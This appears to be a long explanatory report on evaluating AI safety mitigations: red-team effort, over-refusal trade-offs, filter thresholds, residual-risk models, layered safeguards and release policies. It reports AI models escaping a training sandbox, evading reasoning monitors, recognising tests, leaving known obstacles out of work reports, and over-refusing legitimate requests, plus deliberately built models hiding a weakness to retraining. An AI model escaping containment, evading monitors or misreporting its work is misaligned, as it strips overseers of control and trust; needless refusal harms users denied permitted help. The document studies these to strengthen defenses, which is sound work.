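Ordinary tests could not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals. The altered models were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, one altered model did worse than its original and another did better. A classifier using the models' internal activity gave nearly identical results for the altered and original models.

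Jiang and colleagues then attacked both versions by searching for small internal changes that would make them comply. The search had no information about which change they had used in training. In a separate test, they trained both versions on harmful examples and checked compliance every five steps.

| Starting model | Harmful compliance after the internal attack, original and altered | Average training steps to reach 80% compliance, original and altered |
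|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% and 54% | 10 and 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% and 86% | 17 and 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% and 82% | 25 and 5 |

Random internal changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were not just fragile in general. The altered models also started giving harmful answers sooner when the harmful examples came from a dataset that wasn't used to build them.

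An adaptive search using prompts alone also exposed some of the difference, succeeding on 13 of 25 requests for the altered Llama model and 4 of 25 for the original. Jiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models this way, but the result suggests that the fixed jailbreaks missed the weakness partly because they did not adapt.

Jiang and colleagues built these models deliberately, so the models prove that the problem can exist but not that it is common. None of the four released models with safety training that they tested showed a large weakness of this kind. Even so, a developer that publishes weights should not assume that two versions with the same refusal rate are equally hard to retrain.

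### When to stop

Testers can always try for another day, so the developer should decide in advance how much testing to do, based on the attacker named in its safety requirement. For example, OpenAI assumes in its threat model for ChatGPT Agent that someone trying to cause biological harm would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. FAR.AI's 40 hours of testing is short by comparison.

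The rule of three applies to hours of testing as well as trials. If testers find bypasses at a constant rate, T hours without one give an upper limit of about 3/T bypasses per hour. FAR.AI's 40 hours without a complete bypass are therefore consistent with a rate as high as one every 13 hours. The 1,700 hours spent on Anthropic's newer classifiers lower the limit to about one every 570 hours.

These limits apply only to similar testers with similar access. Total hours can also mislead, because 100 people who each work for 17 hours may never find a bypass that takes one person 40 hours of continuous work. The developer should report the longest time any one tester spent as well as the total.

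The count of testing hours also starts again from zero after each fix. Suppose testers find bypasses after 5, 12 and 30 hours, the company fixes each one immediately, and testing stops at 40 hours. The final version has withstood only 10 hours of attack, so the upper limit on its bypass rate is about one every three hours. A company that hosts its model can continue testing after release and repair what it finds. A company that publishes the weights can't, so it needs a much larger testing budget before release.

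## Measuring side effects and regressions

A chatbot that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, even under attack, but it would be useless. Few mitigations go that far, though many lower the failure rate partly by making the system worse in some other way. The second measurement therefore has to cover more than the risk the developer set out to reduce.

Suppose refusal training lowers the share of scam requests that a chatbot fulfils from 20% to 2%. The chatbot may now also refuse to help a bank employee who wants to warn customers about scams. It may have become worse at writing persuasive letters, including honest ones. Or it may refuse to write a scam script but agree to build a fake bank website, a request the test did not include. To find out, the developer has to run the chatbot from before and after the training on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones,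 on ordinary tests of ability, and on related kinds of harm.

For an agent, over-refusal can mean giving up too easily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not stay within scope well enough, and OpenAI did not release it. A developer that tested only for overstepping would prefer an agent that stops at the first obstacle.

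### Comparing mitigations at the same cost to users

A typical filter gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so a developer can make almost any filter look effective by choosing a low threshold. The table shows hypothetical results for two filters at several thresholds.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked by filter A | Harmful requests blocked by filter B |
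|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 88% |
| 2% | 97% | 96% |
| 5% | 98% | 99% |

If the company tests filter A at a threshold that blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and filter B at one that blocks 2%, B will look slightly better (96% against 95%) but will block four times as many harmless requests. At equal over-refusal, A is better in every row except the last, so the company has to decide how much over-refusal it will accept before it can say which filter is better. It should also set the thresholds on one group of prompts and compare the filters on another, since a threshold that blocks exactly 0.5% of the first group will probably block a different share of the second.

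Refusal training has no threshold to adjust, so a developer comparing two training methods can train several versions of the model with each, using different amounts of refusal data. The developer then measures harmful answers and usefulness for each version and compares the methods at equal usefulness. The share of legitimate tasks that the model completes correctly is a better measure of usefulness than the share it doesn't refuse, because a vague or wrong answer doesn't help the user either.

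Matching matters less when one method is better on both measures. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that safe-completion training improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training. Safe-completion training teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between full help and refusal. OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3 and also ran controlled experiments, which are the better evidence.

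The comparison also has to use the same kind of account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. On the same model, a tester with a flagged account could therefore measure more over-refusal than a tester with an ordinary one.

### When one request in 10,000 is harmful

Suppose a company chooses filter A, which blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless.

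| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked** | 95 | About 5,000 | About 5,095 |
| **Let through** | 5 | About 994,900 | About 994,905 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful. The developer would not notice this in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With 1,000 of each, the filter would block 950 harmful prompts and five harmless ones, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocked would be harmful. The filter's error rates on harmful and harmless prompts are the same in both cases, but harmful prompts are 5,000 times as common in the test.

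Blocking about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one stopped might be reasonable if the harmful answers could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if they were only rude jokes. At that rate, the company also shouldn't ban people after a single block, because nearly all of those banned would be innocent.

At this base rate, small changes in over-refusal affect many requests. Raising the share of harmful requests blocked from 95% to 99% would stop four more per million requests, while lowering the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent about 1,000 needless refusals. The company could also send the 5,095 blocked requests to a slower, more accurate check before refusing them. If that check confirmed 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, the system would stop about 90 harmful requests and only 100 harmless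 ones. Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers have two stages for a similar reason.

The rate of wrongly blocked requests can be much higher for some users than the average. If 10,000 of the million requests came from biologists and the filter wrongly blocked 20% of those, biologists would account for 2,000 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests. The rate for everyone else would be about 0.3%.

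Measuring a 0.5% rate takes a lot of harmless prompts. If the filter blocks five of 1,000, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or roughly 2,000 to 12,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. The prompts should be a random sample of real requests. Prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, are useful for finding over-refusal, but a rate measured on them will be too high.

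### Matching changes inside the model

What a comparison holds equal can determine which mitigation performs better. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues showed this for two ways of changing a model's behaviour while it runs. The first uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and switches off those most closely linked to refusal. The second, dense steering, shifts the model's overall activity along a single direction linked to refusal. Supporters of the first method expect it to cause fewer side effects because it changes only selected features.

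The main experiments tested how precisely each method controls refusal by trying to make models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. With the methods at their default strengths, switching off features did less damage to general knowledge in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. But it also had less effect on refusals, and a weak intervention can seem free of side effects because it does very little.

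Luo and colleagues therefore compared the methods in two ways. In one, they chose settings that produced equal harmful compliance and measured how much ability the model lost with each method. In the other, they chose settings that changed the model's internal activity equally and measured how much harmful compliance each method produced.

Even the second comparison was unfair at first, because the feature method changed one layer of the model (one of the steps through which it processes text), while dense steering spread the same total change across all the layers. When Luo and colleagues applied dense steering only at that layer, the result reversed, and dense steering produced more harmful compliance than the feature method at every matched size of change, by up to 29 percentage points. Switching off features also reduced the model's abilities when the change was large.

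On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the feature method kept a big advantage, but only over dense steering spread across all layers. This is weak evidence for the feature method, since the same comparison had been misleading on the 9B model. Dense steering preserved more of the model's abilities on the opposite task of adding refusals, which is closer to what a safety team wants. A developer choosing between the methods should compare them at equal over-refusal or equal usefulness, because users don't care how much the model's internal activity changed.

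With 3,200 of its roughly 16,000 features switched off, the 9B model often gave garbled answers, which made the comparison harder because the safety grader sometimes marked them as unsafe. Luo and colleagues screened for garbled answers automatically by checking each answer's length, the variety of its words, the share of letters among its characters, and repeated phrases. They also used a second grader to judge whether the answer carried out the harmful request. On the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the two graders agreed barely more than chance would predict, and most of the apparent jailbreaks were errors by the safety grader. That model's mathematical reasoning also collapsed.

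The same error could make a mitigation look like a regression. Suppose the grader flags 30 of the original model's 200 answers, all of them coherent and harmful. It flags 60 of the mitigated model's 200 answers, but 45 of those are gibberish. The flagged rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, while the rate of coherent harmful answers has halved from 15% to 7.5%. The mitigated model is less harmful but now produces gibberish, and neither rate alone shows both changes. The developer should count gibberish separately and also test the model's abilities, because a fluent answer can still be wrong.

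### Finding changes that nobody listed

A developer can write tests only for side effects it has thought of. In May 2026, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, proposed a way to look for the others:

1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups by topic, and both versions of the model answer the same prompts.
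2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes one difference between the versions, such as "the new version gives more warnings".
3. A language model acting as judge reads the description and a new answer, without knowing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version.
4. If the scores separate the two versions by more than chance would explain, the difference counts as confirmed. Another language model then summarises the confirmed differences.

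Pope and colleagues use several controls against false reports. They split the answers by prompt, using some prompts to propose differences and others to check them, so the judge can't confirm a description merely because it fits the examples that suggested it. They also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which should keep false findings to about 5% of the confirmed differences, and test each description on other topics to see whether the change is general.

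To test the method, the researchers gave one copy of a Gemini model a hidden instruction to adopt a particular persona and compared it with an unaltered copy. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even though they counted only prompts about other personas. On average, 65% of those prompt groups led to a correct description. Given one answer from each copy, the judge would rank them correctly about 94% of the time on the original topic and 88% on other topics, compared with 50% for guessing.

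This is good evidence that the method can find a change that affects much of what a model writes, as an instruction to adopt a persona does. A rare side effect would be harder to find. A sample of 20 answers would contain no examples of it about 36% of the time if it appeared in 5% of answers, and 98% of the time if it appeared in one answer in 1,000.

Pope and colleagues then studied real changes to models. In one case, developers had trained a Llama model on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Another case was knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences for each.

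| Prompt set | After reasoning training | After knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and beliefs | 108 of 135 | 41 of 135 |
| Prompts that tend to draw out stereotypes | 25 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

They conclude that the method can distinguish large changes from subtle ones. The first row supports this, because reasoning training should affect a model more broadly than editing a few facts. The second row is evidence against it, so a developer shouldn't use the number of confirmed differences to measure how much a model has changed.

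Pope and colleagues also report that the method does not produce false differences when a change has no effect or when the prompts are unrelated to the change. This makes its positive findings more credible, but the method will also miss a side effect if no prompt triggers it. A confirmed difference may also be harmless. If a developer learned that its refusal training had added warnings to medical answers, it would still have to decide whether that was bad, then write a fixed test to measure it.

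### Regressions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2

When a score gets worse, the developer first has to rule out a faulty test. In December 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of jailbreaks. It traced some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression in handling requests for help with illicit activity. OpenAI had removed prompts that all its models handled safely, which made the test more sensitive to such changes but also raised the failure rate above that of the full set.

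OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 models before release because of a regression in jailbreak resistance. It published the models' system card on 17 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in the first tests. OpenAI then adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. thezvi describes the regression as only partly mitigated, so the released models may still be easier to jailbreak than their predecessor. The fix looks more complete for biology, at least in SecureBio's test, where an updated variant refused every request even without its classifiers.

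Weaker resistance to jailbreaks matters more in these models because they are also more capable. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Adjusting a refusal boundary, much like changing a filter's threshold, can improve the jailbreak score even if the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Infobae reports that OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on high-risk cyber requests, accepting that this limits some legitimate research. Both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra on permitted cybersecurity tasks, but they are better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the restrictions are a more likely cause than a loss of skill. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response to the models' greater cyber abilities,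 so the jailbreak repair may explain only part of the lost usefulness.

OpenAI would need to test the same model with the old and new boundaries, on the same jailbreaks and legitimate requests, to measure the effect of the repair. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't isolate that effect because much else changed. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes any improvement on a retest harder to interpret. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

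At least one defence became much stronger. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an adaptive test in which automated attackers tried to extract the model's private reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy. On average, the attacks worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. An overall robustness score that averaged this result with the jailbreak results could easily have hidden the jailbreak regression.

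OpenAI followed these models with a separate GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation in ChatGPT. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version resists jailbreaks better but refuses slightly more legitimate requests in a test of difficult prompts. On harmful requests that combine text and images, it did better than GPT-6 Sol overall but slightly worse in the extremism category. The extra refusals may be a minor side effect of better resistance, or the model may simply have become more cautious. OpenAI could find out by comparing the jailbreak resistance of the old and new versions when both refuse legitimate requests at the same rate.

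## Estimating the risk that remains

A developer may know how often attacks succeed and how much its safeguards inconvenience ordinary users, but still not know how much harm to expect after release. The risk that remains once the mitigations are in place is the residual risk. For misuse, a simple estimate has three factors:

expected harms = number of attackers × chance that each gets help past the safeguards × chance that this help leads to harm

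Safeguard tests measure only the second factor. For accidents, the first factor would be the number of tasks that people give the model.

### Retries and more capable models

In a hypothetical case, 200 people a year try to misuse a chatbot, and 1% of those who get its help go on to cause serious harm. New safeguards cut the success rate per attempt from 90% to 10%. If each person tries once, expected harms fall from 200 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.8 a year to 0.2, a reduction of 89%.

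People who get a refusal can try again, though. If each person makes ten independent attempts, nearly everyone gets past the old safeguards and about 65% (1 − 0.9^10) get past the new ones. Expected harms then fall by only about 35%, from about 2 to 1.3.

The last factor can also change. In the final column, the developer puts the new safeguards on a more capable model, whose help leads to harm 2% of the time.

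| Attempts per person | Old safeguards | New safeguards | New safeguards, more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ten | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With ten attempts each, expected harms are higher than before the safeguards improved. In that case, the last factor would only have to rise from 1% to about 1.5% to cancel the gain, compared with 9% if each made one attempt.

Retrying helps an attacker less when they need many successes. OpenAI measured a 0.2% success rate for attempts to extract GPT-6.2 Astra's private reasoning. At that rate, someone who needs a single piece of reasoning has an even chance of getting it after about 350 independent attempts. But unless they find an attack that works reliably, a rival who needs 10,000 pieces would have to make about 5 million attempts, up from about 18,500 at the earlier rate of 54.0%.

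AI can also affect the number of attackers and the damage each one does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three effects: attacks become more likely to succeed, attackers can launch more of them, and they can target larger and better-defended victims. The three-factor formula omits the last effect because it counts every harm equally. Multiplying by the average damage per harm includes it and gives a result in dollars or deaths per year.

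### What a safety case has to argue

An estimate of residual risk is useful only as part of an argument that the risk is low enough, known as a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British military standard, which requires the argument to cover a given use in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot behind an API therefore doesn't cover a version people can download.

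If the model can't help with the harm even without safeguards, the developer can make an inability case. Once the model can help, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will keep enough people from getting that help.

In either case, the developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Critics can then challenge a specific step, which is difficult when a company publishes only a list of scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to match the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its first guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they don't cover release.

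### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

The AI Security Institute wants developers to be able to base release decisions on thresholds for measurements of their safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues work through how a hypothetical developer could do this.

The attacker in the example is a novice who works alone, has less than $30,000 and needs more than two weeks for a serious attempt. The developer's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T.

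The developer first has a red team try to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests. For each tester, it plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. Real bans would waste the testers' time, so the system notifies testers of bans without enforcing them. The developer then adds the time a separate team needed to get a new account.

Next, an "uplift model" converts this effort into risk:

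R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on an attempt, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

The developer calculates R without the assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with the safeguarded one. Experts estimate most of the inputs. The red-team results determine how far the safeguards shift p(t):

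p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker using the unprotected assistant gets answers to Q requests a day, so r answers take r/Q days. The safeguards add E(r) days to that time, but once the attacker has the r answers, the chance of success is the same as without the safeguards.

In the invented example below, evading the safeguards doubles the time needed to get any given number of answers. Someone who spends 60 days therefore gets as many answers as someone with the unprotected assistant would in 30.

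| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 120 days | 20% | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes per 100 attempts | | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

With 100 attempts a year, we would expect 0.4 successes without the assistant. The unprotected assistant adds 2.6 expected successes, and the safeguarded version adds 0.6. If T is 0.7, the developer can release the safeguarded version.

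A delay reduces risk only if it is long compared with the attempt. If an attacker spends one day finding a universal jailbreak, they lose one day of a 30-day attempt instead of 15, and the risk hardly changes. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours that the institute measured for biological safeguards would therefore reduce the risk very little in this model if an attacker had to spend that time only once. Patches and bans matter because they can force the attacker to spend it repeatedly.

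T depends on how much risk is acceptable, so it can't come from the red team. Clymer and colleagues suggest translating the risk levels in the developer's policy into numbers. The aim is for the safeguarded model to pose no more risk than a less capable model that the policy would accept without safeguards.

Red-teaming continues after release, when testers may also use attacks they find online or buy on black markets. If the risk is forecast to rise above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

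Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough. In the simulation, novices start attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Because attempts take a long time, the risk rises gradually, taking three months to pass T in their example. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's inputs.

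### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is difficult for the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed, because a capable assistant may attract people who would never have tried without it. If it doubled attempts from 100 to 200 in the example, the expected number of successes would be 2.0 with the safeguarded assistant and still 0.4 without it, a true increase of 1.6. A developer that tried to be cautious by entering 200 attempts in both scenarios would calculate an increase of only 1.2. The model also uses the same damage per success in every scenario, although an assistant could help an attacker choose a bigger target.

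The argument also depends on the harm being slow. A month's delay may be acceptable if an attacker needs several months, but not if a few answers are enough to break into a computer network within hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave fast harms for future work. This gap is serious now that OpenAI's most capable models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber, because some cyberattacks could be fast.

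Another claim is that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Later evidence that models recognise tests weakens this argument. But this is probably less of a problem here than in tests for scheming, because a red-teamer's jailbreak looks much like a criminal's.

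Many of the smaller claims rest on expert assessment, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are conservative. The evidence that the developer will act within a month is its own written policy. A company that would lose a lot of money by restricting access has a strong reason to question the estimate instead. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than no model.

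### When two layers miss the same attacks

The example developer uses several safeguards, including refusal training, filters and bans. The benefit of combining safeguards depends on how often they fail together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. In general:

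share that gets past both = share that A misses × share of those that B also misses

The developer can measure the last term directly by testing B on attacks that got past A. Testing B on a sample of all attacks gives the wrong number, because the attacks that get past A are often unusually hard to catch.

Two safeguards can miss many of the same attacks even when neither directly affects the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to spot, and each safeguard misses 2% of those. The other 10% are in an obscure code, and each safeguard misses 82% of those, so each misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, about 6.8% of attacks get past both, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give. Attackers who discover the code will use it more often, which makes the overlap worse.

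Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably have similar weaknesses, but a filter and an identity check probably won't. Someone with a stolen identity and a good jailbreak could still get past both.

### Which layers OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes four layers: the model's alignment (its training to act as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves from research to release.

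| Stage | Main layers | Evidence OpenAI offers |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training | Sandboxing and monitoring | Attempts by its strongest models to escape, a replay of the Hugging Face attack, and a real escape in September |
| Use by its own staff | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring | Audits of internal use, recorded incidents and red-teaming |
| Public release | Alignment and system-level controls | Alignment and jailbreak tests, and an account of what its coding sandbox can and can't prevent |

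During training, OpenAI can't yet be sure how well the model is aligned, so it relies more on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This is a demanding test, but the sandbox may still have flaws that those models don't find.

On 20 September, a model in training escaped through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

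This is useful evidence that monitoring can work when the sandbox fails, because nobody planned the escape. But we can't tell from one success how often the monitor would miss an escape. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it expanded the system.

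The monitoring has several stages. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. If each stage saw only what the previous one flagged, the later stages could remove false alarms but couldn't catch anything the probes missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks on the system. Such audits are valuable if they include activity that no monitor flagged.

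An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, which cuts off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop and blocks all requests if the system itself fails. In the September incident, detection and the start of human review took up to 18 minutes, so most of the delay would come before the instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent performance results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts led to a stop.

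When staff use a model for real work, it may have access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, but alignment and monitoring can fail together. OpenAI says monitors work better when a model states its intentions in its reasoning. A model that has learned to hide a forbidden action is both misaligned and hard to monitor, so multiplying the two layers' failure rates would understate the risk.

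The coding tool Codex runs commands in a sandbox on the user's computer. By default, these commands can change files in the project but can't use the network. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a risk that remains. The agent could add malicious code to a program installed in the project, and the user's editor might later run that program outside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, so the user has to rely on the other layers of protection, especially the model's alignment. A developer therefore has to check which layers apply to each kind of harm, because the total number of layers can be misleading.

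Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, although outside groups have begun to check some of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Apollo's work could reveal whether alignment and monitoring fail together. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

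### Are numbers worth having when the inputs are guesses?

A developer that releases a model has in effect decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not it has calculated that risk. Writing down its guesses about the number of attackers and the chance of harm lets other people dispute them, and keeps the developer from assuming that harm falls by the same proportion as the attack success rate.

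Experts can also make some of the guesses better informed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that they link each input to something measurable, such as a model's score on a relevant benchmark, and use that link to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. It describes red-teaming and uplift studies as more comprehensive but expensive. An uplift study, which compares people's performance with and without AI, would provide much better evidence than a benchmark about the last factor in the residual risk formula, though even a successful participant hasn't carried out a real attack.

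The main objection is that the result can look far more precise than it is. The earlier example assumed 200 attackers who make ten attempts each. If the true number of attackers could be anywhere from 50 to 800, and the chance of harm from 0.1% to 10%, then expected harms with the new safeguards could range from about 0.03 to 52 a year. Asking more experts may not narrow this range much, because they may all rely on the same few past attacks.

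The company also has a stake in the estimate. In the uplift example, 100 attempts a year gave an increase of 0.6, below the threshold of 0.7. With 120 attempts, the increase would be 0.72, and the company could not release the model. Nobody could confidently say which number of attempts is right, so a company that wanted to release could easily settle on 100. Choosing pessimistic values for everything would avoid this, but Clymer and colleagues warn that an overcautious estimate can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

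I think the objection rules out using a single number to show that a model is below a threshold, but it is much weaker against using numbers to compare mitigations. The 35% reduction in the retry example is the same with 50 attackers or 800, and with a 0.1% or 10% chance of harm, as long as the mitigation doesn't change either factor. To judge whether a model is below a threshold, the developer should set ranges for the estimate's inputs before seeing the result, preferably with outsiders choosing them, and check whether the answer stays the same across those ranges. If assuming 20 more attempts a year would change the answer, the estimate can't justify the release.

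## Deciding whether to release

After a company estimates the remaining risk, it must decide whether to accept it. Suppose a mitigation cuts a chatbot's failure rate from 20% to 2%. If company policy allows release below 5%, the staff can check the number and release the model. If the policy requires "sufficient" safeguards, the staff must discuss whether 2% is low enough, given who the attackers are, how often they will retry and how much damage they could do. The second policy lets the company consider what a single rate leaves out, but it also lets a company that wants to release persuade itself more easily that the evidence is good enough.

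### From fixed scores to sufficient safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, once before mitigation and once after. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after mitigation was medium or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases a model's level on what it can do without safeguards. For example, a model is High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI can release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands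 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The change made sense because a filter doesn't make a model less capable. A "medium" rating after mitigation could therefore describe either a fairly harmless model or a dangerous one behind a good filter. The newer policy separates a model's capabilities from its safeguards, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend. The old scores were also less objective than they looked, since OpenAI decided which rating a mitigated model deserved. But outsiders knew which rating would block a release under the old rule, and the new one has no equivalent.

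A decision under the 2025 policy has five steps:

1. OpenAI tests the model's dangerous capabilities with its best tools and settings, using a version that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests, such as laboratory studies.
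3. Staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm and choose safeguards for each. They also choose a way to measure each safeguard and a pass mark. A Safeguards Report gives the results, the remaining risk and any limitations of the evidence.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or different release conditions.
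5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Individual safeguards therefore still have numerical pass marks, but OpenAI's published policy doesn't say what they are. The policy also doesn't require OpenAI to run the same prompts with and without each safeguard, so the company may not know how much it depends on any one of them.

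### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Since that revision, version 3, the policy has relied on published Risk Reports, which describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and which mitigations are in place, and then assess the overall risk. Before-and-after results are part of that evidence, but the company no longer promises to pause whenever the evidence falls short.

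Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigations. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. If the available mitigations aren't good enough, the company may pause release or further development.

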